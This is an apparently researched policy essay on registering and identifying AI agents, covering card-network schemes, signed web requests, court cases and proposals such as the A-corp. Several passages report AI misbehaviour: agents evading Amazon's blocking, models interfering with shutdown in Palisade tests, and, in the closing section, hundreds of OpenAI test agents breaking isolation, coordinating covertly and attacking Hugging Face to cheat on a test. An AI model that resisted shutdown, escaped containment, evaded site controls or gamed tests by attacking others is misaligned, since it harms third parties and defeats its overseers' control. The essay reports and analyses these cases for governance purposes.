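But Drake's registrars would be harder to monitor than certificate authorities. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where a bank can spot a false certificate for its own site and researchers can find faulty ones. Drake's registry keeps chip fingerprints private, because they could help someone track an agent's owner. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether a registrar had tested 5,000 real chips or invented 5,000 fingerprints, and Drake acknowledges that the central database couldn't reveal this either.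 He relies on audits and independent testing to catch a dishonest registrar, but DigiNotar had passed its audits. It would also help if the Governance Authority ran surprise tests, trying to enrol fake chips at every registrar and publishing which ones accept them.

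## The case for no new body: companies, contracts and courts

Banks, card networks, web companies and courts already largely decide who can do business online and who pays when something goes wrong. The fifth approach leaves them to govern AI agents too. Parts of it have been running since 2025, while the Estonian and American bills still await votes.

Suppose Warner's bill never becomes law, and Denise still wants a start-up's agent to buy her a dishwasher for at most $600. The shop needs a way to recognise the agent, and Denise needs protection if it misbehaves.

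### Why existing companies might do it better

Companies can move quickly. In May 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, proposed a way for agents to sign their web requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was using it that summer. NIST did not publish its concept paper on agent identity until February 2026. A company can also drop a bad rule in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to repeal one.

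Banks and shops also lose money when they make mistakes. If a thief takes over Denise's agent and spends $900 on her credit card, American law limits her share of the loss to $50, and the card networks' own rules usually reduce it to zero. Her bank or the shop pays the rest, a risk TRUSTe did not face, so both have good reason to check agents carefully.

The switch to chip cards shows how well this incentive can work. American law never required chips, but in October 2015 the card networks changed their contracts so that the loss from a counterfeit card fell on whichever side, bank or shop, had not adopted them. By March 2019, Visa reported, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87 per cent at shops that had adopted chips. Fraudsters moved to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help. So private contracts can change how millions of businesses behave, but they can also push the problem somewhere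 else.

Finally, companies already know their customers. Denise's bank checked her identity when she opened her account, and it can ask her to approve a payment on her phone. A new registrar would have to repeat that work.

### Identifiers with the owner's name in escrow

In the online publication AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) described a voluntary scheme based on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Denise's agent would register with a third-party registry, which would record her as its principal and give the agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". The shop could then see that a legal person answers for the agent without learning who that person is.

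In existing sign-in standards, "pairwise" means each website receives a different identifier for the same user. If the scheme works the same way, the shop and the bank couldn't combine their records about Denise. This would protect her privacy better than an Estonian code, but an investigator would need the registry's help to link what her agent did at the two places.

The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing its AI model and provider, its principal, what it may do and who approved this, and any details a particular industry needs. Neither the Chinese codes nor Drake's registry includes such a record of authority.

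Businesses and others dealing with an agent would choose how much to check. A shop might check nothing when an agent buys a $5 phone case, confirm that the agent has an identifier when it buys a dishwasher, and look up its spending authority when it orders a $20,000 kitchen. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to people needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They suggest stricter checks for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

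A neutral third party could hold Denise's name in **escrow** and disclose it only through due process of law after her agent had caused harm. If the agent placed 40 false orders, for example, the shop could ask a court to order disclosure and then sue her.

Hadfield and colleagues write that their scheme needs no new legislation or government body. It still needs someone to run the registry and hold the escrow, and someone to check that they do so honestly. Banks could plausibly do the first two jobs, since they already verify customers and keep their information confidential. But a registry that competes for agents' fees would be tempted to be lenient, as domain registrars are.

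Optional checks make sense when the relying party bears the loss. A shop that skips them when selling a phone case risks $5 of its own money. They make less sense when someone else would be hurt, as when a laboratory sells biological materials without checking who is buying them.

### How websites recognise a signed request

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, but any program can send any name. **Web Bot Auth**, which Cloudflare proposed, adds a signature. The start-up publishes a public key at a standard address on its website, and its agent signs each request to the shop. The shop fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature covers the shop's address and an expiry time, so a copied signature won't work at another shop and soon stops working at this one.

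This system needs no new registry because the start-up's domain name is the identifier. But the signature identifies only the provider, so the shop can't learn from it who Denise is or that she set a $600 limit.

Anyone can buy a domain name for about $10 and sign requests correctly, so the shop still needs to know which providers to trust. Cloudflare keeps a list of agents it has verified and lets the websites it serves admit or block them. Its competitor Akamai and Amazon's cloud division support the same signatures. Each website ultimately decides which agents to admit, though many small ones will probably keep the settings their web company recommends.

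Web Bot Auth works best for agents that run on the provider's servers. If the start-up put its secret key in a program on Denise's laptop, anyone who extracted the key could sign requests in the start-up's name.

### How card networks admit agents

Mastercard and Visa both announced programmes for agent payments in April 2025. Under its Agent Pay programme, Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay. It issues a token, a substitute card number that works only for a particular agent and within the limits the cardholder has approved. If Denise's agent tries to spend $900 when she has approved less, the payment fails, regardless of how the agent arrived at that figure.

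Visa added its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It builds on Web Bot Auth, so a shop can check that Visa has approved an agent before the agent reaches the checkout.

The networks therefore act as registrars, since they admit agents and can remove them. Denise's bank can also decline a payment, and the shop can turn an agent away. An agent removed by one network could still apply to the other's programme, so removal would be a severe penalty only if both networks imposed it.

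Existing rules decide who pays for ordinary fraud. When a thief uses a stolen card online, the shop usually bears the loss, unless it used an extra check that moves the loss to the bank. The case is harder when Denise chose the agent herself and it ignores her instructions. American law treats a card payment as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Denise gave the agent her card, so her bank may well refuse a refund.

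With a signed record of her instructions, Denise could prove that she had said $600. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, creates such a record by having users sign a "mandate" that states what they want to buy and on what terms. Whether the start-up then owed her $300 would depend on its terms of service, or on a court.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Hadfield and colleagues argue that existing law, including tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), can hold people responsible for agents without making agents legal persons. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity is an early test of how courts would apply that law.

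The suit concerns Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots of Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have told Amazon an agent was active and let Amazon block the agent.

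Amazon tried to block the assistant anyway. It alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to get past the block.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction to keep Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its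 customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The appeals court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, had argued in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a brief it filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, that this reading would also deter journalists and researchers who collect information from websites.

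The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not setting up a new legal regime for agents. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law or on different facts, and it left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service with users. It did not decide whether an agent must identify itself.

On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove this, it might also be able to revive the hacking claim, because the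 ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new personal agent, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon showed users a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed." Deutscher (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that those conditions require agents to identify themselves in their web requests, and that Amazon complains Muse doesn't. Manic (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that robots.txt was no help because Muse gave no name for the file to list.

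Contract law is hard for Amazon to use against an agent's provider, because Amazon's clearest contract is with its customers. If Denise lets an unidentified agent into her account, Amazon can close the account, but that punishes her for a decision the provider made. To succeed against the provider, Amazon would probably have to show that the provider had also agreed to the terms or had wrongly led customers to break them.

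The case also shows how slowly courts work. Ten months after Amazon sued, the courts had given only a provisional answer about one word in the hacking laws. Such a narrow ruling offers some protection against a bad general rule, since the next court can reach a different answer about different software, but it is little help to a company that must decide this month how to build its agent.

### Singapore's guidance without a registry

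A government can still help without registering anything. In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make particular people accountable for the agent, add technical controls, and tell users enough to use it responsibly.

It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to whoever supervises it, and that an agent never have wider permissions than the person it acts for. It also recommends human approval before actions that are risky or hard to undo. For example, a shop in Singapore might let its purchasing agent reorder paper on its own but require a manager to approve a new supplier.

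Nobody checks whether companies follow this advice. But organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do, and a court deciding whether a company was careless could compare its conduct with the guidance. A company that let an agent spend without any limit would then have more trouble defending itself. Such guidance could make court rulings more predictable, at much lower cost than a register.

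### Rules written by large companies

Private schemes give a few companies a great deal of power. Visa handles more than 60 per cent of American debit card payments, according to the US Justice Department, which sued it in 2024 for allegedly monopolising that market. If Visa set a high fee for approving agents, a start-up would have few alternatives.

Defenders can reply that Web Bot Auth is an open method any provider can use for free, and that Visa and Mastercard compete for agents' business. This is a good answer about the signatures but a weaker one about the lists of approved agents, which their keepers control. A government register wouldn't necessarily be fairer to small companies either, as the worries about China's registrars showed.

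A more immediate problem is that companies can exclude rivals. Amazon has its own shopping tools, including one called Buy For Me, and Perplexity accused it of being "more interested in serving you ads," as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest dishwasher doesn't look at advertisements, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's annual advertising revenue at $68 billion. The article reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

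Amazon replies that an outside service should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says Muse appears to capture customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. In Perplexity's case, the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of such security risks limited, though the company's concerns may be sincere.

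Customers can also shop elsewhere. Etsy and Walmart agreed in 2025 to let people buy their products inside ChatGPT, so an agent that Amazon excludes still has places to shop. If enough customers prefer shops that admit agents, Amazon may start admitting them too.

But exclusion also gives agents a reason to hide. A shop can block Denise's agent more easily if the agent signs its requests than if it pretends to be Denise. Perplexity's choice of user-agent string fits this incentive. A private scheme will attract honest providers only if they gain something by identifying themselves, such as a payment token that works, and a shop that wants no outside agents has no reason to offer one. Warner's duty to admit agents is one answer. Competition law is another, but it can take longer than most start-ups could wait. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and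 a judge ordered remedies only in September 2025.

### Harm outside the contract

Contracts mainly protect the people who sign them. Suppose Denise's agent sends 50,000 requests overnight to a small repair shop's website while comparing prices. The site goes down, and the shop loses $2,000 in bookings. The shop has no contract with Denise, the start-up or the card network, and since the agent bought nothing, there is no payment to reverse.

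Tort law can protect such a victim without a contract, and a signed request would show which company to complain to. In Hadfield and colleagues' scheme, third parties as well as customers could ask the registry to trace an agent. These measures would help, but suing the start-up could easily cost the repair shop more than $2,000. If the same agent harms 500 small businesses, each may reasonably decide not to sue, and the start-up pays for none of a $1 million loss. A regulator could bring one case for all of them. A class action might do the same, where the law allows one and a lawyer finds it worthwhile.

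The card programmes also don't cover actions that involve no payment. Visa can stop Ruth's agent from overspending, but it doesn't check the £14,000 of expenses on her tax return. The best reply is that other institutions already control access in other fields. HMRC could issue credentials for tax software, and a hospital could decide which agents may read its records. Each knows its own risks better than a general registry would. But Ruth's agent would then need a separate credential for each institution, so its actions would again be hard to link.

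Even when an agent does pay for something, it can avoid the card networks by using cryptocurrency, which generally has no bank to check its owner's identity and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues worry that strict limits on ordinary payments would push rogue agents towards cryptocurrency. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use it unless a human has explicitly authorised it. This would restrain the agents of participating companies, but a criminal could use a model whose developer had not trained it that way, or retrain one that anyone can download.

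## What should be registered: the person, the provider or each running agent?

Estonia would register a code for a person's software, Warner's bill would register companies, and China gives codes to single agents. The best choice depends on what tends to go wrong. A registry of providers can identify the company that shipped a faulty version, but only a registry of running agents can identify the one copy that an attacker has hijacked. Running agents are by far the hardest to list, because there is no agreed way to count them.

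### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, opens with a story set in 2030, in which an AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet and the user agrees. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small open-source models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

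This story could involve one agent, eighteen or dozens, depending on how they are counted. Counting models would make the assistant and its copies one agent. Counting running copies would give eighteen, although all of them began identical and worked on the same job. Grouping the software by purpose might combine several companies' models into a single agent. Deciding where one agent ends and another begins is called the **individuation problem**.

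Agents also change over time. A provider replaces the model, the user rewrites the instructions, and tools are added or removed, while the name stays the same. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server and gets a new model, yet its user still treats it as the same agent. The paper defines the agent by its lasting identity, memory and code. But anyone can copy a memory, and one question in the paper is whether two processes with the same memory are both the original. Inspecting the two copies would not answer this, but a registrar could settle it with a rule, for example that the owner names one copy as the successor and the other needs a new entry.

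### One person with 150 agents

Suppose Priya imports furniture on her own and runs 30 agents, ten from each of three providers. Each agent starts four sub-agents at the same provider, for a total of 150 agents and sub-agents. One sub-agent pays £4,800 to a fraudster who sent a fake invoice. Assume the bank's log contains whatever identifier the registry issued.

| Registry of | Entries | What the entry tells an investigator | Narrowest thing the registry can revoke | Priya's agents that stop |
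|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 1 | Priya's software made the payment | Priya's code | 150 |
| Providers | 3 | Which company's software made it | The company's registration | 50, plus its other customers' agents |
| Running agents | 150 | Which sub-agent made it | That sub-agent's credential | 1 |

The bank already knows whose account the money left, so the investigator learns from the registry of persons only that software made the payment. That helps if Priya denies making it, but it doesn't help the investigator find a company or a log. Separate mandates would make revocation less drastic, because Priya could withdraw her software's authority to pay and let all 150 agents go on reading emails and preparing orders.

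The investigator can use the registry of providers to find out which company to ask. The company's records may identify the sub-agent, and the company can stop it without affecting the others. If the company kept no records, the investigator has only narrowed the search from 150 agents to 50. Deregistering the company over one payment would be excessive, but it might be right if a new version of its software were paying fake invoices for hundreds of customers.

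Only the registry of running agents can identify the individual sub-agent, so that the investigator can stop it and leave the other 149 running. But if its parent agent accepted the fake invoice and passed it on, the parent can start another sub-agent and pay the next fake invoice. The investigator would then want to stop the parent and its four sub-agents, which leaves 145 running. She can do that only if the registry records which agent started which.

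Such a registry would also be enormous. If each of Priya's agents starts four new sub-agents every hour, she adds 2,880 entries a day, and a million people like her add almost three billion. Four is a modest number, since Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model cited by Arbel and colleagues, can direct up to 100. Many sub-agents would finish within minutes, so there would be nothing left to revoke by the time anyone investigated.

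A registry could avoid most of this by listing only the 30 lasting agents and letting them vouch for their sub-agents. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol, lets a parent agent create limited identities for its sub-agents. Each token is tied to one running copy and expires when that copy stops. The bank could log the whole chain from sub-agent to parent. Something still has to issue all the tokens, and *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) acknowledges that giving each identity its own token increases their number. But issuing a short-lived token takes much less work than checking an applicant and keeping a permanent entry.

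### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose registering a new kind of legal entity. They separate two tasks. **Thin identity** ties an agent's action to a human who may be responsible for it, as all the registries in Priya's example try to do. **Thick identity** sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved.

They think thin identity is insufficient because the human often couldn't have prevented the harm. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree in a legal system that can punish only Walmart. Walmart may have known nothing of the plan, but the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone. Similarly, Priya can't check every decision 150 agents make, and trying would use up the time they were supposed to save her. The agents are better placed to avoid the harm, so the law should give them a reason to avoid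 it.

For that to work, the penalty has to fall on the right unit. The article illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing one deters neither. Copies of an AI system might resemble either pair. The article cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. So the existence of other copies can affect how a model behaves, and it's hard to know in advance which copies to treat as one unit.

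The proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or **A-corp**, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. When Priya sets one up, she gives its master key to an AI manager, and anything signed with that key is legally the A-corp's act. The manager can issue sub-agents tokens with narrower powers, such as one for reading invoices and another for making payments of up to £100.

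A **national registry of public keys** would list each A-corp, its owner and the keys used to sign on its behalf. It could also record the limits on each key. Priya's bank would look up the key, check the signature and the £100 limit, and refuse the £4,800 payment. If a £90 payment proved fraudulent, an investigator could follow the token back to the master key and then to Priya. The A-corp couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law wouldn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate party.

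All 150 agents could therefore operate under one registry entry, and nobody would need to decide how many there were. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring A-corps for agents that take significant actions in public, and requiring businesses to check their credentials.

### Why damages might influence software

The argument is that liability would work because an agent needs money and computing power to reach any goal. The A-corp would hold both, and a court could take them away. Suppose an A-corp has £50,000, and its manager can save £2,000 with a shortcut that carries a 10 per cent risk of £30,000 in damages. The expected damages are £3,000, more than the saving, so a manager that is good at reaching its goals should refuse the shortcut. This doesn't require the manager to be conscious or afraid, and the article doesn't claim that it would be.

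Arbel and colleagues expect the same pressure to produce thick identity. A manager that gives a system with different goals the master key could lose everything the A-corp owns. It therefore has reason to give broad powers only to systems that have the same goals, and narrow tokens to the rest. Managers that judge badly will run out of money and computing power. The A-corps that survive should each behave like one agent with consistent goals, without anyone having to look inside the models.

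This elegantly avoids the individuation problem, but it depends on real agents responding to legal penalties. The article invites sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives. A model that responds to a penalty in a simulation won't necessarily do so halfway through a long job, when nobody has mentioned the penalty. An A-corp's survival also depends more directly on profit than on good behaviour. One that cheats 1,000 customers and has to compensate ten of them may outlast an honest competitor.

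The owner can also weaken the incentive. A footnote in the article acknowledges that an owner might take all of the A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it up. If Priya empties the account every Friday, the manager never has more than a week's takings to lose. The article suggests that owners might pay AI systems a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. That might restore the incentive, but I suspect few owners like Priya would agree to it.

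### Thinly funded shells and personhood

An A-corp with only £500 can lose at most £500, not £30,000. The same shortcut then has an expected loss of £50 and still saves £2,000, so taking it makes financial sense for the manager. An owner could exploit this by putting each risky job in a separate, nearly empty A-corp. The authors favour limited liability, so victims could normally claim only what the A-corp holds.

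They reply that registering and funding each A-corp would cost money, and that careful businesses would avoid poorly funded ones. Courts can also make the owner pay personally ("pierce the veil") if the owner funded the company inadequately or used it for fraud. If all this proved too weak, the law could increase owners' liability or even make it unlimited.

Registration would deter shell companies only if the fee or required capital were fairly high. Careful businesses can protect themselves, but a stranger harmed by an agent never chose to deal with it. Victims also can't always rely on veil piercing, in which a court makes shareholders pay what their company owes. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that the article cites, a man hit by a taxi sued Carlton, a shareholder in ten companies with two cabs each. The cabs carried only the minimum insurance, $10,000. The court held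 that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make Carlton pay.

Compulsory insurance would be a more direct remedy, provided the minimum coverage matched the harm an A-corp could do. Insurers would charge more for managers with bad records, so Priya would have a reason to choose a good one.

Other critics would see the A-corp as an indirect way to grant AI legal personhood. Jack Balkin, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues quote, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues answer that companies have been legal persons for centuries without anyone attributing feelings to them, and that humans would own every A-corp.

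That answers the moral worry well, but the practical worry remains. Priya trades in her own name, so a victim with a valid claim against her can pursue her savings. If she moved her agents into an A-corp, the victim could normally reach only the money inside it. The authors argue that punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm deters nobody. But damages also compensate victims, and an owner who pays for all the harm has reason to run fewer risky agents.

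The registered keys, limited tokens and traceable chain of authority would be useful even without the new legal entity, since Priya or an ordinary company could hold the master key. The entity is worth its extra risks only if AI managers behave better when their assets are at stake.

### Fingerprints of the system itself

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. Several researchers have therefore tried to tie identity to the system's files or behaviour.

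The stricter method hashes each file, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the system refuses a request unless the model, the tools and a hash of the agent's standing instructions match the approved versions. The researchers tested this only in simulation, and the check runs once, on entry, so it would miss a later swap. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats the program itself as the agent's identity, and any change to the program makes the proof fail.

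Even a harmless update therefore stops the hash from matching until someone approves the new version. If Priya's three providers each update their software weekly, somebody has to approve 156 versions a year. If she also edits the instructions of all 30 agents every week, that adds 1,560. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a way to save some computing time by measuring only newly added parts, but someone still has to decide whether to accept them.

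A copy, by contrast, passes the check. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that agents built from the same release share one model hash, which can identify the release but not the individual agent. Telling copies apart requires giving each one its own key, ideally stored in a chip designed to prevent the key from being extracted.

A dishonest operator could report the approved hash and run something else, so it also matters who takes the measurement. A security chip can sign a record of what the machine loaded. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a small test that tied an outcome to such a record, and the check rejected a forged outcome. The test used a stand-in for the model, so it is evidence more about the signing method than about working agents.

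Outsiders usually can't inspect a model on a company's servers, but they can watch what it does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one version a test failed temporarily, and the researchers recorded whether the agent retried at once or looked for the cause. Using many such habits, they identified the model from among 24 in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

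The method did worse when some of the models were missing from its reference set. With one harness, it correctly identified and accepted 76 per cent of samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 15 per cent from unknown ones. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 agents, 50 of which secretly run an unregistered model. At those rates, the test would catch about 43 of the 50 but would also wrongly flag about 230 honest agents. A failed test could therefore justify an inspection, but not revocation.

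A legitimate upgrade might also look like a substitution until the regulator collected new reference samples, because the method could tell apart successive releases of the same model family. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that changes in instructions, safety policies and random settings can also disturb a behavioural fingerprint. Ramil and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance so that, for example, an agent that normally responds in 200 milliseconds triggers an alert at 280 but not at 230. A slow network could still set off the alert, and a malicious model with similar behaviour would not.

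Behaviour does not distinguish copies either. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website that told six web agents apart from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100 per cent accuracy. It recognised the type of agent, so Priya's ten agents from one provider would probably look the same. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to imitate a registered one, which a determined fraudster would try.

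Fingerprints are therefore best suited to a provider's entry, as evidence of which version it is running, while separate keys distinguish the agents. For the riskiest steps, a relying party might not need to identify the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that independent parties check the conditions for each requested action and sign a result valid only for that request and for a limited time. Before Priya's £4,800 payment, for example, a warehouse might be asked to confirm that the furniture had arrived. If it could not, the bank could refuse to pay the fake invoice without knowing which of the 150 agents had sent the request. This check would be too much trouble for a box of pens, but reasonable for a large payment to a new supplier.

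### What would settle the matter

On present evidence, the most practical design is to register providers and let people record what they have delegated. Long-lived agents would get their own keys, and their sub-agents would get temporary tokens. Better incident records could change this conclusion by showing what causes most losses. If the main cause is faulty versions, a short list of providers might be enough. Separate credentials would be easier to justify if most losses came from hijacked copies.

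Researchers could also compare the registries by staging a few hundred harmful payments among volunteer businesses and giving different investigators access to different registries. They would then measure how often each investigator found the cause, how long it took, and how many uninvolved agents she stopped.

Testing the A-corp requires a different experiment. Researchers could give agents real budgets and occasional chances to profit by breaking a rule, then vary how much money the agents could lose and how likely they were to be caught. If violations fell as the possible loss rose, even when the agents had no sign that they were in a test, the case for making AI systems liable would be much stronger. If violations didn't fall, the A-corp would mainly protect its owner from victims' claims.

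## Would a registry stop agents that nobody registers?

A registry can't directly stop an agent that isn't registered, and the people who run the most harmful agents have the least reason to register them. Its defenders expect that once most honest operators have registered their agents, banks and websites can refuse the rest or slow them down. This works only if registering is harder for criminals than for honest people, and if banks and websites can tell an agent from a person.

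### Why the worst agents would stay out

Suppose a fraudster called Victor runs 500 agents that place orders with stolen card numbers. He would ignore a law requiring him to register them, since he is already committing a more serious crime. Omar's bicycle shop would comply, which means paying a fee, waiting for approval and keeping a log. If this costs Omar £200 a year in fees and time, and 100,000 small businesses like his comply, the total cost is £20 million a year.

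Escaped systems are an even harder case, because somebody has to apply for a registration, and a developer that doesn't know its agent has escaped can't do that.

Victor's agents may not look unregistered either. With a stolen password, they can pass for the customer, as Ruth's agent passed for Ruth. A registry could even make the problem worse if a bank relaxed its other checks whenever a request came with a valid credential.

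### What refusing the unregistered achieves

Registration still changes what relying parties can infer about unregistered agents. Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 requests from agents, of which 200 are harmful. Assume that registered agents send 90 per cent of the honest requests and 30 per cent of the harmful ones. These percentages are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

The registered agents then send 8,820 honest requests and 60 harmful ones. The unregistered agents send 980 honest requests and 140 harmful ones. One in eight requests from unregistered agents is harmful, compared with one in 148 from registered agents. If the shop refuses all requests from unregistered agents, it stops 140 of the 200 harmful requests and turns away 980 honest ones.

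Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If a harmful order costs the shop £90 and an honest one earns it £6, refusal prevents £12,600 in losses and gives up £5,880 in earnings. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time and these two amounts stay the same.

| Assumption | Harmful requests stopped | Honest requests turned away | Net result for the shop |
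|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of honest and 30% of harmful requests come from registered agents | 140 | 980 | gains £6,720 |
| Harmful actors register freely, so the harmful share is also 90% | 20 | 980 | loses £4,080 |
| Half of the 140 unregistered harmful requests switch to stolen credentials | 70 | 980 | gains £420 |
| Only 20% of honest requests come from registered agents | 140 | 7,840 | loses £34,440 |
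| 99% of honest requests come from registered agents | 140 | 98 | gains £12,012 |

When harmful actors register as readily as honest ones, the shop can't use registration to judge whether a request is harmful. Of the 1,000 unregistered requests, 20 are harmful, the same 2 per cent as among all requests. A small fee won't prevent this, because if Victor makes £90 from each order, he recovers the price of a £40 security key on the first one. The registrar would have to check his legal identity, or revoke his key before he had used it more than once or twice.

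Stolen credentials eliminate almost all of the shop's gain, and they also lead an investigator to the victim rather than the thief. The numbers are the same if 70 of the harmful agents pass as human customers instead. The shop could ask everyone without an agent credential to prove they are human, but Denise would then have to do so even when she shops for herself.

Delaying orders from unregistered agents is often better than refusing them. The shop might hold each unregistered order until the customer confirms it with a code sent to her phone. If 90 per cent of honest customers confirm and 20 per cent of the harmful orders still get through, the shop stops 112 harmful orders and loses only 98 honest ones.

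Any of these policies may just send Victor to a shop that doesn't check. That still helps the first shop, but total fraud falls only if most of the shops worth defrauding adopt similar checks.

### How many agents identify themselves

The row in which few honest agents register is probably the most realistic for the web today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

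Most of the agents were also hard for websites to identify. Only seven of the 30 had a stable, published name for their web requests and a published list of the internet addresses they used, which lets a website check the name. Six used names like that of the ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. The maker of Browser Use, another of the agents, advertised that it could get past systems designed to block bots and browse "like a human."

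If the shop could verify the same share of honest requests, seven in 30, refusing all unverified requests would turn away about 7,500 honest ones to stop 140 harmful ones. The real share could be much higher, because the Index counts products rather than traffic and ChatGPT has far more users than most of the others. The Index also relies on public documents and information from developers, not on tests of how the agents behaved. Its figures are almost a year old, but the problem persisted in September 2026, when Amazon made its complaint about Meta's Muse.

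An agent that gives its name may still ignore a site's rules. Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* describes a test in which 12 assistants were asked to read a page that the site's robots.txt file disallowed. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity obeyed the file. This was one round of tests on one site, so it shows little about any particular product, but it suggests that a shop shouldn't judge whether an agent is criminal or well behaved just by whether it is registered.

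### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that nobody had registered or authorised attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Warner cited the attack in support of his bill. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company had detected the break-in itself and had a log of more than 17,000 events. But it didn't know which model the agents ran on, and it couldn't name a culprit when it reported the incident to law enforcement.

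The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents had attacked Hugging Face to look for a way to cheat on the test.

**How many agents took part** depends on whether each model or each running copy counts as one agent, which is an example of the individuation problem. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* referred to two agents, one for each model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluator METR carried out with Redwood Research, counted running copies. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200,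 which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's own report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

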